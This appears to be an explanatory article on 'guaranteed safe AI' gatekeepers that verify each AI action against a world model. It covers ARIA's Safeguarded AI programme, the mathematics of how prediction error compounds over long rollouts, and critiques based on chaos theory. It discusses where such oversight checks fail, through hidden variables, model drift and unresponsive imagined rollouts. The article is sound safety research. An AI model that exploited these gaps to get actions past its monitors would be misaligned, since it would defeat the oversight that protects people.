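# How world-model error compounds over long sequences of verified actions

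## Checking actions against a model of the world

A world model describes how an action changes the state of the world. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) use one to check each action before an AI system takes it. A second system predicts the action's outcome with the world model and allows the action only if that outcome is acceptable. This approach is appealing for power grids and medical devices, where nobody wants to learn by trial and error. But no model of the real world is exact. Each approved action changes the state from which the next action starts, and each prediction builds on an earlier prediction or estimate. Errors too small to matter in any single check can therefore accumulate over thousands of checks.

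### One cycle of the gatekeeper

An AI system might decide when to charge and discharge a large battery on an electricity grid. The *state* is everything about the grid that affects what happens next, including the charge in the battery, the demand in each district, and the temperature of the power lines. An *action* is something the AI can do, such as discharging at two megawatts for five minutes. The *world model* takes a state and an action and returns the next state, a range of possible next states, or a probability for each possible next state. Engineers may write it by hand from known physics, or a learning algorithm may fit it to data.

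The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It has to use the terms of the world model: a rule that no line may go above 90 °C is useless if line temperature is not among the quantities in the model. The *verifier* is the program that works out whether an action meets the specification according to the model. The *gatekeeper* is the whole safeguard, the system that lets an action through or stops it. One cycle goes like this:

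1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The gatekeeper takes its current estimate of the state and runs the model forward to get a predicted next state. To see further ahead it feeds that predicted state back into the model, and so on. Such a chain of predictions is a *rollout*.
3. The verifier checks every predicted state in the rollout against the specification. If one fails, the gatekeeper blocks the action, and either the AI proposes another or a simpler fallback controller takes over.
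4. If they all pass, the battery carries out the action.
5. Sensors measure part of the new state, the gatekeeper updates its estimate, and the next cycle begins.

The *check horizon*, h, is the number of steps the gatekeeper looks ahead when it checks an action. The *sequence length*, n, is the total number of verified actions the system carries out. If the battery acts every five minutes and the gatekeeper looks an hour ahead, h is 12, and n over a year of operation is 105,120. Passing every check makes the whole year safe only if two conditions hold that a one-hour look-ahead does not establish: the model and the state estimate must still be good enough at the last check, and there must always have been an acceptable action left to take.

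### Who proposes this, and why

The term "guaranteed safe AI" comes from a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* starts from the limits of testing. ChatGPT was tested for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can reveal faults, but passing them gives little assurance about inputs that nobody tried. The paper calls for AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

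They also hold that tests are especially weak over long periods, because the situations a system meets drift away from the ones its developers tested. This is one of their reasons for wanting an explicit model. They therefore expect world models to be especially useful over long periods, which also give a model's errors the most time to grow.

A guaranteed safe system, as the paper defines it, has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must provide a quantitative assurance. The strongest is a formal proof, but a bound on the probability of violating the specification also counts, as does an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value as computation increases. Because the assurance holds relative to the world model, the paper says the model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible,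 err on the side of including too many outcomes. People should also be able to monitor the model while the system runs, since its assumptions may hold only part of the time.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Levels 2 and 3 are causal models, often machine-made, that people can test against known science or audit in full. A Level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a faithful simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

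Accuracy on past data does not by itself move a model up this scale. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a driving model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions. Safety engineers need to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and correlations do not establish that. This limitation is particularly relevant to a gatekeeper, which always uses the model to predict the effects of an intervention.

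### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a gatekeeper was a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed using frontier AI models for most of the labour. They would search for proofs, help experts write the world model and the specification, and help produce controllers simple enough to verify. Each proof would come with a certificate that a small, separately verified program could check, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof.

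Dalrymple allowed for two arrangements. Engineers could certify a controller once, before deployment, or the controller could use a fast verifier to check its decisions during operation, as in the cycle described above. The second arrangement helps when checking every possible case in advance would take an exponential amount of computation. In both arrangements, the guarantees proposed in the thesis cover finite horizons, and the controller switches to a backup policy whenever verification of the main one fails.

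The thesis also had a screening rule relevant to error growth. Early applications should be predictable in principle, "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions", and should not lack detailed measurements. The candidates included grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and weather prediction, although weather is the textbook case of sensitivity to initial conditions.

The engineering work also had a political aim. A convincing demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should run only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that they could agree on this without giving up too much.

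In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the skills the strand was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. He thought it more likely than not that he would have picked no team. The £18 million set aside for the strand went instead to open-source software that people and AI agents can use to write models and specifications and check proofs.

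*Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis of May 2026 under the old title, adds a second reason for the change. In it, Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its precedent is HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. The new thesis keeps the first one's proposal for run-time monitoring, in which software compares incoming observations with the mathematical model and flags anomalies that could affect safety. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

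Accumulating error is easier to limit in the new starting point, software, because a program's behavior follows from its code and the machine it runs on, so a model of it can be nearly exact. Ammann's later targets are harder to model. In energy, transport and medical devices, she envisages a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, certified as a unit, and the model has to describe physical processes and sometimes people. For epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics, Ammann does not aim for certified autonomy, and she suggests that verification may only be able to check that a model is consistent, not that it is correct. HACMS does not show how a gatekeeper would perform over a year on a power grid.

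### Why the length of the sequence matters now

When AI systems answered one question at a time, n was small and the issue was mostly theoretical. It now matters in practice because agents act over longer sequences. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

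According to METR, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unaided. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The time horizon does not convert into a value of n, and it comes from software work, not from grids or hospitals.

METR's measure is still relevant because of what METR counts as a long task. A typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A thousand separate one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. In such work, later actions depend on earlier ones, so a gatekeeper that misjudged the result of one action would carry the mistake into its check of the next. A safety guarantee would also need a success rate far above one half. Even a reliable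 model gives a weaker guarantee over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note in passing that if the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as n grows.

### Three ways for error to enter

Error can arise within a single check, before the checked action is carried out. The *one-step error* ε bounds the distance between the model's prediction and the true next state when the prediction starts from the true current state. Only the first prediction in a rollout could start from the true state. Suppose the model's prediction of a power line's temperature after five minutes is half a degree too low. The next prediction starts half a degree too low and adds its own error, and by the twelfth, the gatekeeper may be approving an action based on a temperature that is off by several degrees.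 The size of the error depends on h and on whether the modelled system tends to damp or amplify errors.

Error also builds up between checks because the gatekeeper has only a sensor-based estimate of the true state. Battery controllers, for example, often cannot measure stored charge directly, so they keep a running total of the current flowing in and out, and a slight bias in the current sensor accumulates from hour to hour. Even a gatekeeper with a perfect model and a check horizon of one step would make errors, because every rollout would start from an inaccurate state estimate. Good measurements limit this drift in the quantities they cover. A *hidden variable*, one that affects safety but that the model omits or the measurements cannot reveal, can still drift unnoticed.

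Over the whole run, the system's own actions can push the world outside the conditions the model was built for. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and an early safety record would then no longer be good evidence. They tell readers to assume that such shifts will happen, since the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. On the grid, a battery that makes night-time power cheap might lead households to buy electric cars, and a demand model fitted to last year's households would then be wrong even if every sensor were perfect. Run-time monitoring is mainly a defence against this. It has to detect that conditions have changed and work out what the change means for safe operation, as Zou says of a vehicle that runs into worse visibility than its engineers validated it for.

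The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shortening h does not correct a biased current sensor, and installing a better sensor does not update an outdated model of demand.

Researchers have responded to the problem in four ways. Some conclude that guarantees about the real world can't be made over long sequences of actions and that developers should stop promising them. Others use an *over-approximation*, a model that returns a set of outcomes certain to include the true one, and approve an action only if every outcome in the set is acceptable. A more practical approach is to accept an imperfect model and either correct it with fresh measurements before the next check (*re-grounding*) or look only a few steps ahead and keep a trusted fallback available. Many machine-learning researchers try to learn models that stay accurate over longer rollouts.

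## How a one-step error grows along a chain of predictions

Each of these responses depends on an assumption about how quickly a small prediction error becomes a large one. For a single rollout, the one-step error ε and the *growth factor* L limit how quickly the error can grow. L is the most by which one step of the dynamics can multiply an existing error.

### The recursion and its three regimes

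Let e(t) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps. The next prediction starts from a state that is off by e(t), and one step can stretch that gap to at most L·e(t). The model is also inexact, which adds at most ε. So

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

When the rollout starts from the true state, e(1) is at most ε, e(2) at most ε + Lε, and e(3) at most ε + Lε + L²ε. Every step adds a fresh error of up to ε, and each later step multiplies it by up to L. The series adds up to

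e(n) ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1,

and to nε when L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.1, the bounds are:

| Growth factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 116 | 13,780 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L) however long the rollout. The temperature of a power line behaves this way, because a hotter wire loses heat faster, so a prediction that starts too hot drifts back towards the truth. The half-degree error in the earlier example grows to 6 degrees over twelve steps if L is 1, but to only about 2.3 degrees if L is 0.8. A battery's charge has L close to 1, because an estimate that is one kilowatt-hour too high now will still be one kilowatt-hour too high in five minutes. A pole balanced on its end has L above 1, because a slight tilt makes it fall faster.

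Halving ε halves the bound in all three regimes, but the number of steps this adds depends on L. At L = 1, a model twice as accurate can run twice as long before it reaches the same error. At L = 1.1, it can run only about seven steps longer, whether the original rollout was 50 steps or 500. Halving ε also adds a roughly fixed number of steps in chaotic systems such as the weather, which is why they matter so much to the argument against long guarantees.

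A gatekeeper also never starts from exactly the true state. An initial error e(0) adds Lⁿ·e(0) to the bound. If e(0) is 0.1, this term is 11.7 after 50 steps at L = 1.1 and about 0.0005 at L = 0.9. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests this in world models that work in language by planting a made-up fact in the model's internal state and following its effect over longer and longer horizons. The false fact stayed when each prediction fed into the next, but faded when the model reasoned its way to the later state without feeding its own predicted states back in.

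### What L means for a learned model

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. It is the largest factor by which applying the same action to any two states can multiply the distance between them. A neural network is a chain of simple functions, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their constants, so engineers can cap it by limiting the size of the network's weights.

The standard result for learned models comes from *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018). Its bound also covers random outcomes, where the model predicts a probability distribution, so it measures the model's error with a distance between distributions. This is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the world randomly adds or subtracts 5 at each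 step and the model randomly adds or subtracts 5.1. By some common measures these two distributions are completely different, because they have no outcomes in common, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1.

If the model's one-step error in this sense is at most Δ for every state and action, the error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). This is the recursion again, with Δ in place of ε and K in place of L. Here K is the smaller of the model's constant and the world's, because the proof can compare the rollout with reality through either what the model predicts from the true state or what the world would do from the predicted state. Asadi and colleagues also showed that no tighter bound is possible using only Δ and K. If the world multiplies the state by K, and the model does the same but adds a constant offset Δ, the error equals the bound at every step.

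Making the model smoother lowers K, but a very smooth model of an unstable system is wrong, so its Δ goes up. Asadi and colleagues saw both effects when they trained networks with different caps on the weights for two standard control problems, a pole on a moving cart and a swinging pendulum. When they trained controllers inside the learned models and tested them on the actual tasks, intermediate caps gave the best controllers on both.

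Two of the theorem's conditions cause problems for a gatekeeper. Δ has to hold for every state and action, but a test set measures the error only in visited states. The theorem also assumes the actions are fixed in advance, whereas a real controller reacts to what it measures. This feedback can change L a great deal. A pole balanced on a cart has L above 1 without control, but when a good controller moves the cart, small differences in tilt shrink toward zero. Bounds for reacting controllers therefore need to include the controller. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, gives a bound with terms for how sharply the controller's actions change with the state.

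Some systems have no finite L. Near a circuit breaker's threshold, a tiny error in the predicted current can change whether the model predicts a trip, so the ratio of output distance to input distance has no upper limit. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such discontinuities among the reasons long rollouts are brittle in tasks with a lot of physical contact, and finds that no existing mitigation eliminates compounding error.

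### From distance to reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn to act from numerical rewards, have mostly asked instead how wrong the model is about the total reward that a way of acting will earn. The classic answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their algorithm explores an unknown environment and has to decide when it has visited a state often enough to trust its estimates there. The lemma specifies how accurate those estimates must be for the model's predicted total reward over T steps to be close to the real total. The required accuracy tightens only polynomially as T grows. If it tightened exponentially, the algorithm would need an exponential number of visits to learn to act well over long horizons.

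A simpler version for a task of H steps shows where the growth comes from. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model has the rewards right, and its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_T in total, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then at most ε_T/2 of the probability is on the wrong states. (If the model gives one state 1% too much and another 1% too little, ε_T is 0.02.)

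Now replace the model with the real world one step at a time, starting at the beginning, and ask how much the expected total changes with each replacement. Lecture notes from WPI (2025), Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, give the exact identity: the changes add up to the whole difference between model and world, and each one is the model's error at that step weighted by the reward still to come. Counting steps from 0, a mistake at step i can affect the H − i − 1 steps after it. It therefore costs at most (ε_T/2)(H − i − 1). Summing over all steps gives

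error in expected reward ≤ ε_T·H(H − 1)/4.

If the model can also be wrong about the reward by up to ε_R per step, that adds ε_R·H. The square appears because a longer task has more steps at which the model can go wrong and more later reward that each error can affect.

For large H this bound stops making sense, because it exceeds the total reward available. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the cause. The usual proof counts a fresh ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long task that comes to more than all the probability there is. They kept track of the *overlap* instead, the share of probability on which model and world still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. When the rewards are right, their bound is H − (2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᴴ). For ε_T =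 0.02, the two bounds compare like this:

| Steps H (also the maximum reward) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 300 | 449 | 205 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The bounds nearly agree over short tasks, where the error can grow with the square of the horizon. Over long tasks the growth becomes linear, because once the model's predictions have diverged from the real environment, each step can add at most one unit of reward error. Lobel and Parr also built an example in which a good state lasts forever in the real environment but has a 1% chance of ending at each step in the model. The error in this example equals their bound exactly, so no proof can give a smaller bound from the same assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains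 have to come from how engineers train the model.

These bounds apply to one fixed way of acting. If a planner uses the model to pick the plan with the highest predicted reward, that plan's actual reward can fall short of the best plan's by up to twice the bound, because the predicted reward may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

### When errors compound exponentially

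The distance between predicted and true states grows exponentially when L stays above 1, but only until it is as large as the range of states the system can reach. Error in expected reward over a fixed number of steps doesn't grow this way, because each step's reward has a limit.

The model's error about the probability of an accident grows more slowly still. By the overlap argument, the chance that model and world have diverged by step n is at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ⁿ, which never exceeds n·ε_T/2. The error therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps and then levels off. The exponential term in the formula describes the shrinking chance that model and world still agree. The error is still a serious problem over 105,120 steps, but it grows more slowly than one that multiplies by 1.1 at every step.

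The average distance between predicted and true states is a poor guide to whether a model is accurate enough for safety. If a line's limit is 90 °C, a one-degree error in its predicted temperature is harmless at 60 °C, but at 89.5 °C it may change whether the line is judged safe. A large error in the predicted demand for one district can have no effect on safety if the lines there have plenty of spare capacity. A gatekeeper needs the error to be small in the quantities its specification mentions, near the limits it sets.

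*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model with only 1% error per step "can diverge dramatically" from reality. How far it can diverge depends on L, so an engineer can infer very little about a long rollout from the 1% alone. If the 1% is a fixed amount on some scale, the bound on the error after 100 steps is 10% of the scale at L = 0.9 and 100% at L = 1. At L = 1.1 it is more than a thousand times the scale, which in practice means that the prediction is worthless.

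### An experiment with chosen growth rates

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested this by building systems whose stability they could set in advance. Each was a linear system with three state variables and one control input. Its next state was a matrix times the current state, plus the effect of a random action and a little noise. They set all the matrix's eigenvalues to the same number, ρ. In the long run, a disturbance dies out if the magnitude of ρ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories to predict one step ahead, then fed each network's predictions back into it and measured the error on 100 other trajectories.

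In the stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady level instead of continuing to compound. How stable the system was hardly mattered for values of ρ below about 0.25, but the predictions got much worse as ρ approached 1. Above 1, they diverged so fast that the researchers could not plot the error.

Other factors mattered less. More noise raised the level of the error but did not make it compound faster. Going from 3 state variables to 81 made little difference to the rate, as long as the researchers kept the matrix from growing with the number of variables. The network's size and depth also had little effect. The researchers also tried three simulated robotics tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a robot arm to a target (the "reacher"), and stabilising a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The errors differed a lot between tasks, and no type of model was best on all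 of them.

Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the linear systems, a dummy model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network. In a stable system, the effect of the starting state fades, so a rollout's error can stay bounded simply because the rollout has drifted to a typical state and the real system is never far from one. A bounded error is useful to a gatekeeper only if the bound is smaller than the safety margin.

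The experiment also shows that the recursion can greatly overestimate the error. L is the most that a single step can stretch an error, and a matrix can stretch some errors a lot in one step even when all its eigenvalues are small. In these systems the usual one-step measure, the matrix norm, could be as high as 3. With L = 3, the bound after 50 steps is more than 10²³ times ε, while the measured error in the stable systems stayed flat. For a linear system, measuring distance differently can bring L down to just above the largest eigenvalue. But Lambert and colleagues point out that even the eigenvalues are often hard to work out for a complicated robot. A gatekeeper that then used the worst-case L would block nearly all actions. Using the measured growth rate instead would let useful actions through, but without a guarantee.

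### What recent diagnoses add

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied worlds made of connected parts, such as a set of software agents and the tools they call. They derived the same recursion, with a growth factor that depends on how densely the parts are connected, and tested it on seven kinds of network with 50 nodes each. The estimated factors ranged from 8.7 for a simple chain to 224.9 for a network where every node connects to every other. A factor of 8.7 at every step would multiply an error by about 10³⁰ over 32 steps.

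The measured errors were far smaller than that. The median squared error after 32 steps was between 0.00017 and 0.0005 on all seven networks, and it was smallest on the fully connected one. Between steps 4 and 32 it barely grew or fell slightly. When Song and Cai injected errors into the models with fixed connections, the errors quickly died out, so the true growth factor must have been below 1. However, one basic type of model was badly wrong from the first step, and some rollouts diverged, including in all three runs on networks with a few highly connected hubs. Song and Cai report that larger estimated factors go with faster error growth, but the growth rates are so close to zero that the estimates are of little use for predicting how large an error will get.

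Song and Cai's analysis of networks whose connections change is more useful. There the model has to predict both the state of each part and which parts are connected, and a mistake about one causes mistakes about the other. Suppose that errors in the states and errors in the connections would each shrink to 0.9 of their size per step on their own. If each also adds 0.2 of its size to the other, the combined error grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. The same could happen on a power grid if separate teams tested a model of demand and a model of line temperatures, found each stable, and then ran them together. In all 108 models that Song and Cai trained on changing networks, the estimated combined factor was larger than either factor alone. After 32 steps on changing networks, models trained with fixed connections had errors about 11 times as large as those of models trained on changing ones.

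In a real rollout it can be hard to tell whether old errors are growing or new ones are being added. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of a world model for quadrotors, partly separates the two by comparing normal rollouts with predictions that start from the true state at each step. It also measures how much error each further step adds. Around step 30, a conventional model was still adding about 0.14 per step and the new one about 0.06, and neither had levelled off.

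All of this assumes that ε stays the same along the rollout. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*. They examined DreamerV3 on a task in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk. DreamerV3 is a widely used system that learns a world model and trains its controller on imagined rollouts. They asked whether these rollouts contain only *kinematics* (plausible sequences of positions and speeds) or also *dynamics* (the effects of forces such as friction and contact with the ground).

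The researchers measured how far each step of the body's up-and-down motion departed from simply continuing at the same speed. This departure was about 180 times as large in the imagined rollouts as in the physics simulator over 16 steps, and about 30 times as large over 64. A model that only ever continued the current motion would score zero, but size alone isn't enough to judge a model, because the departure should also change when the forces do. To test this, the researchers varied the ground friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. On slippery ground the walker's gait collapsed and its reward fell from about 650 to about 200. The simulator's motion changed measurably with friction, while the imagined motion stayed the same within statistical error. In the simulator, the departures spiked when a foot hit the ground. The imagined rollouts had a brief jolt at the start and then a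 smooth tail, whatever the friction.

The model had trained only on normal ground, which might have explained the result, so Schäfer and colleagues trained another on the full range of friction. Its rollouts still did not respond. Adding noise to the joint positions did change the imagined motion, so the measure could detect at least some changes.

The cause is less certain than the title suggests. Before each rollout, the model received only five observations covering an eighth of a second, less than one stride. That may be too short for any model to infer how slippery the ground is. The study also covers only one simulated body and one family of models. In the test where friction varied during training, the difference between simulator and model was too small to establish directly with 20 rollouts per setting.

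Either way, such rollouts would show much the same smooth walk on ice as on a dry floor, so a gatekeeper that relied on them could approve the same steps on both. An engineer who had measured ε on the dry floor would be using the wrong value for ice in the recursion, and a small L would not correct that error.

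## The case that long guarantees are out of reach

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will soon get strong guarantees about how an AI system behaves in the physical world. He thinks a proof will at best cover a rough approximation of that behavior for a short time. Nora Ammann, who later became director of ARIA's programme, considers this one of the two most substantive critiques she has encountered. She answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

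### Proofs about models

Dickson's first point is that a proof about a system doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit in the onboard computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Makers of self-driving cars also have no proof that their cars won't crash, though they have spent heavily on safety and would profit enormously from one.

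To cover the threats that worry people most, a model would also have to include human bodies and minds. Dickson says that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating that person's body and mind for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need the starting state as input. In 2024, a Google team finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

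Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates over-claim. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, biologists cannot yet say what much of the RNA in the human body is. He also thinks that a world model just replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time working out what could go wrong and why. His first objection is a problem for the error bounds in the previous section, which all assume that the one-step error ε is known, because nobody can quantify the error from an undiscovered process.

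Neither critic calculates how long a guarantee could last. The mathematics of chaos supplies the missing argument.

### How quickly a forecast runs out

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proved that small errors grow in systems that stay within limits but never settle into repeating themselves. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it was in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then nearly repeat its past. The weather stays within limits and does not repeat itself, so small differences in the weather can't stay small. No measurement is exact, so Lorenz concluded that an acceptable forecast of the exact state in the distant future may be impossible, even if nothing about the system is random.

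The theorem does not give the speed of growth. The usual measure of that is the *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. While the error is still small,

e(t) ≈ e(0)·exp(λt).

A positive λ in a system that stays within limits is the usual sign of chaos. The exponent is closely related to the growth factor L, but L is the most that any single step can multiply an error, while λ describes the average over a long run. If a is the largest error that the user can tolerate, the forecast is useful for a time

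T ≈ (1/λ)·ln(a/e(0)).

This is the *predictability time*. It grows only with the logarithm of the initial precision, so long forecasts require very precise measurements of the starting state. Suppose the error doubles every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and the initial error is a thousandth of what the user can tolerate. The forecast then stays within tolerance for about 20 days. Each further thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting state adds about 20 more days.

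| Length of forecast | How many times smaller than the tolerated error the initial error must be |
|---|---|
| 20 days | 1,000 |
| 40 days | 1 million |
| 100 days | 10¹⁵ |
| 1 year | 10⁵⁵ |

For comparison, the Earth is about 10¹⁷ times as wide as an atom.

A better model helps no more than better measurements do. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write much better models of much more complex systems, which could make a big difference where the obstacle is labour. But in this example, making both the model and the measurements 1,000 times more accurate would still add only about 20 days.

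Short tests can easily miss this kind of growth. An error that doubles every two days grows by a factor of only 1.0012 in each five-minute step of the battery controller, and by 1.5% over the gatekeeper's one-hour look-ahead. An engineer who tested the model an hour at a time might well conclude that L was 1.

How fast error grows also depends on the starting state. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, shows this with Lorenz's 1963 equations in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024). From some states a small ring of uncertainty doesn't grow for a while, and from others it soon spreads over most of the possible states. A gatekeeper could use this to predict further ahead on some days than on others, but a guarantee for a whole year would also have to cover the days when uncertainty spreads quickly.

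### When better measurements stop helping

In 1969 Lorenz argued that, contrary to the formula, better measurements of the atmosphere may not always extend how long a forecast stays accurate, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position of a large storm system double in about three days, those in a single cloud double sooner, and those in the eddies inside the cloud double sooner still. The small errors then spread to the larger scales.

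Palmer explains the consequence with an idealised example. Suppose forecasters have perfect observations and a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes, treating the air inside each box as uniform. Its forecasts are good for 7 days. A bigger computer lets them halve the width of the boxes, so the remaining error starts at a smaller scale. If errors grow twice as fast there, the improvement buys only 3.5 more days. The next halving buys 1.75 days, and the total is

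7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days,

however small the boxes become.

More generally, if each halving adds r times as much time as the one before, the limit is 7/(1 − r) days. It is 35 days for r = 0.8, and there is no limit if r is 1. The 1963 equations have no small scales of this kind, so a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. According to *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014), Lorenz meant the phrase "butterfly effect" for the stronger claim of 1969, although most people now use it for the weaker one. His 1969 calculation gave limits of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

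The size of r depends on how much of the atmosphere's energy is in small motions. If the energy falls steeply enough as the motions get smaller, small-scale errors grow no faster than large-scale ones, and the limit disappears. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he emphasised results with too much energy in the small motions at the scale of weather systems, where theory and observation favour a steeper fall. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that large-scale errors may often be what limits regional forecasts. In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion. The formula for the predictability time is much better supported than the absolute barrier, and it is enough to rule out a year-long forecast of a system whose errors double every few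 days.

Many machines depend on the atmosphere, though few are as turbulent. If a grid runs largely on wind and sunshine, nobody can forecast its supply for a particular afternoon two months ahead. A learned model may also understate how fast errors grow. Palmer describes an experiment in which researchers made the initial errors 1,000 times smaller than usual. The errors then grew rapidly in physics-based weather models but hardly at all in an AI model, so an engineer who used the AI model to estimate error growth would have badly underestimated it.

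### Bounds instead of forecasts

Defenders of the gatekeeper reply that safety rarely requires a full forecast. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The prediction can be true without being exact, and making it does not require complete knowledge of the starting state.

Lorenz's paper contains good evidence for this reply. His three equations describe a layer of fluid heated from below, where heating drives the motion and friction slows it. Lorenz showed that in equations of this type, friction outweighs the heating whenever the state is far enough from a certain central point, so every trajectory ends up inside a fixed sphere and stays there. For the parameter values he used, the sphere's radius works out to about 39. Inside it, the variable z, which measures how much the moving fluid distorts the vertical temperature profile, can't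 exceed about 77. We can therefore guarantee that z will never exceed 80 once the state is inside the sphere, even though nobody can forecast its value far ahead.

In simulations, z settles to values below about 50. If the safety limit were 60, the settled system would never exceed it, but the sphere would be too loose to prove that. The proof also assumes that the heating is constant. If an AI controlled the heating, the bound would have to cover every sequence of settings the AI could choose. Making such bounds tight enough to be useful is the main difficulty with over-approximation.

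Ammann answers Dickson's virus example in the same way. Predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible simulation. But to guarantee that a virus can't infect human cells, she argues, it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins can interact with any protein on the surface of those cells to let the virus in. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

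Some statistics also remain predictable after the state has become unpredictable. Lorenz (1975) distinguished forecasts of the order in which states occur from what he called climatic predictions of the second kind, such as how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would change the long-run statistics of the weather. Similarly, a grid operator may know how many windless afternoons to expect next winter without knowing which ones. That is enough to decide how much backup to build, but not to approve a particular discharge on a particular afternoon.

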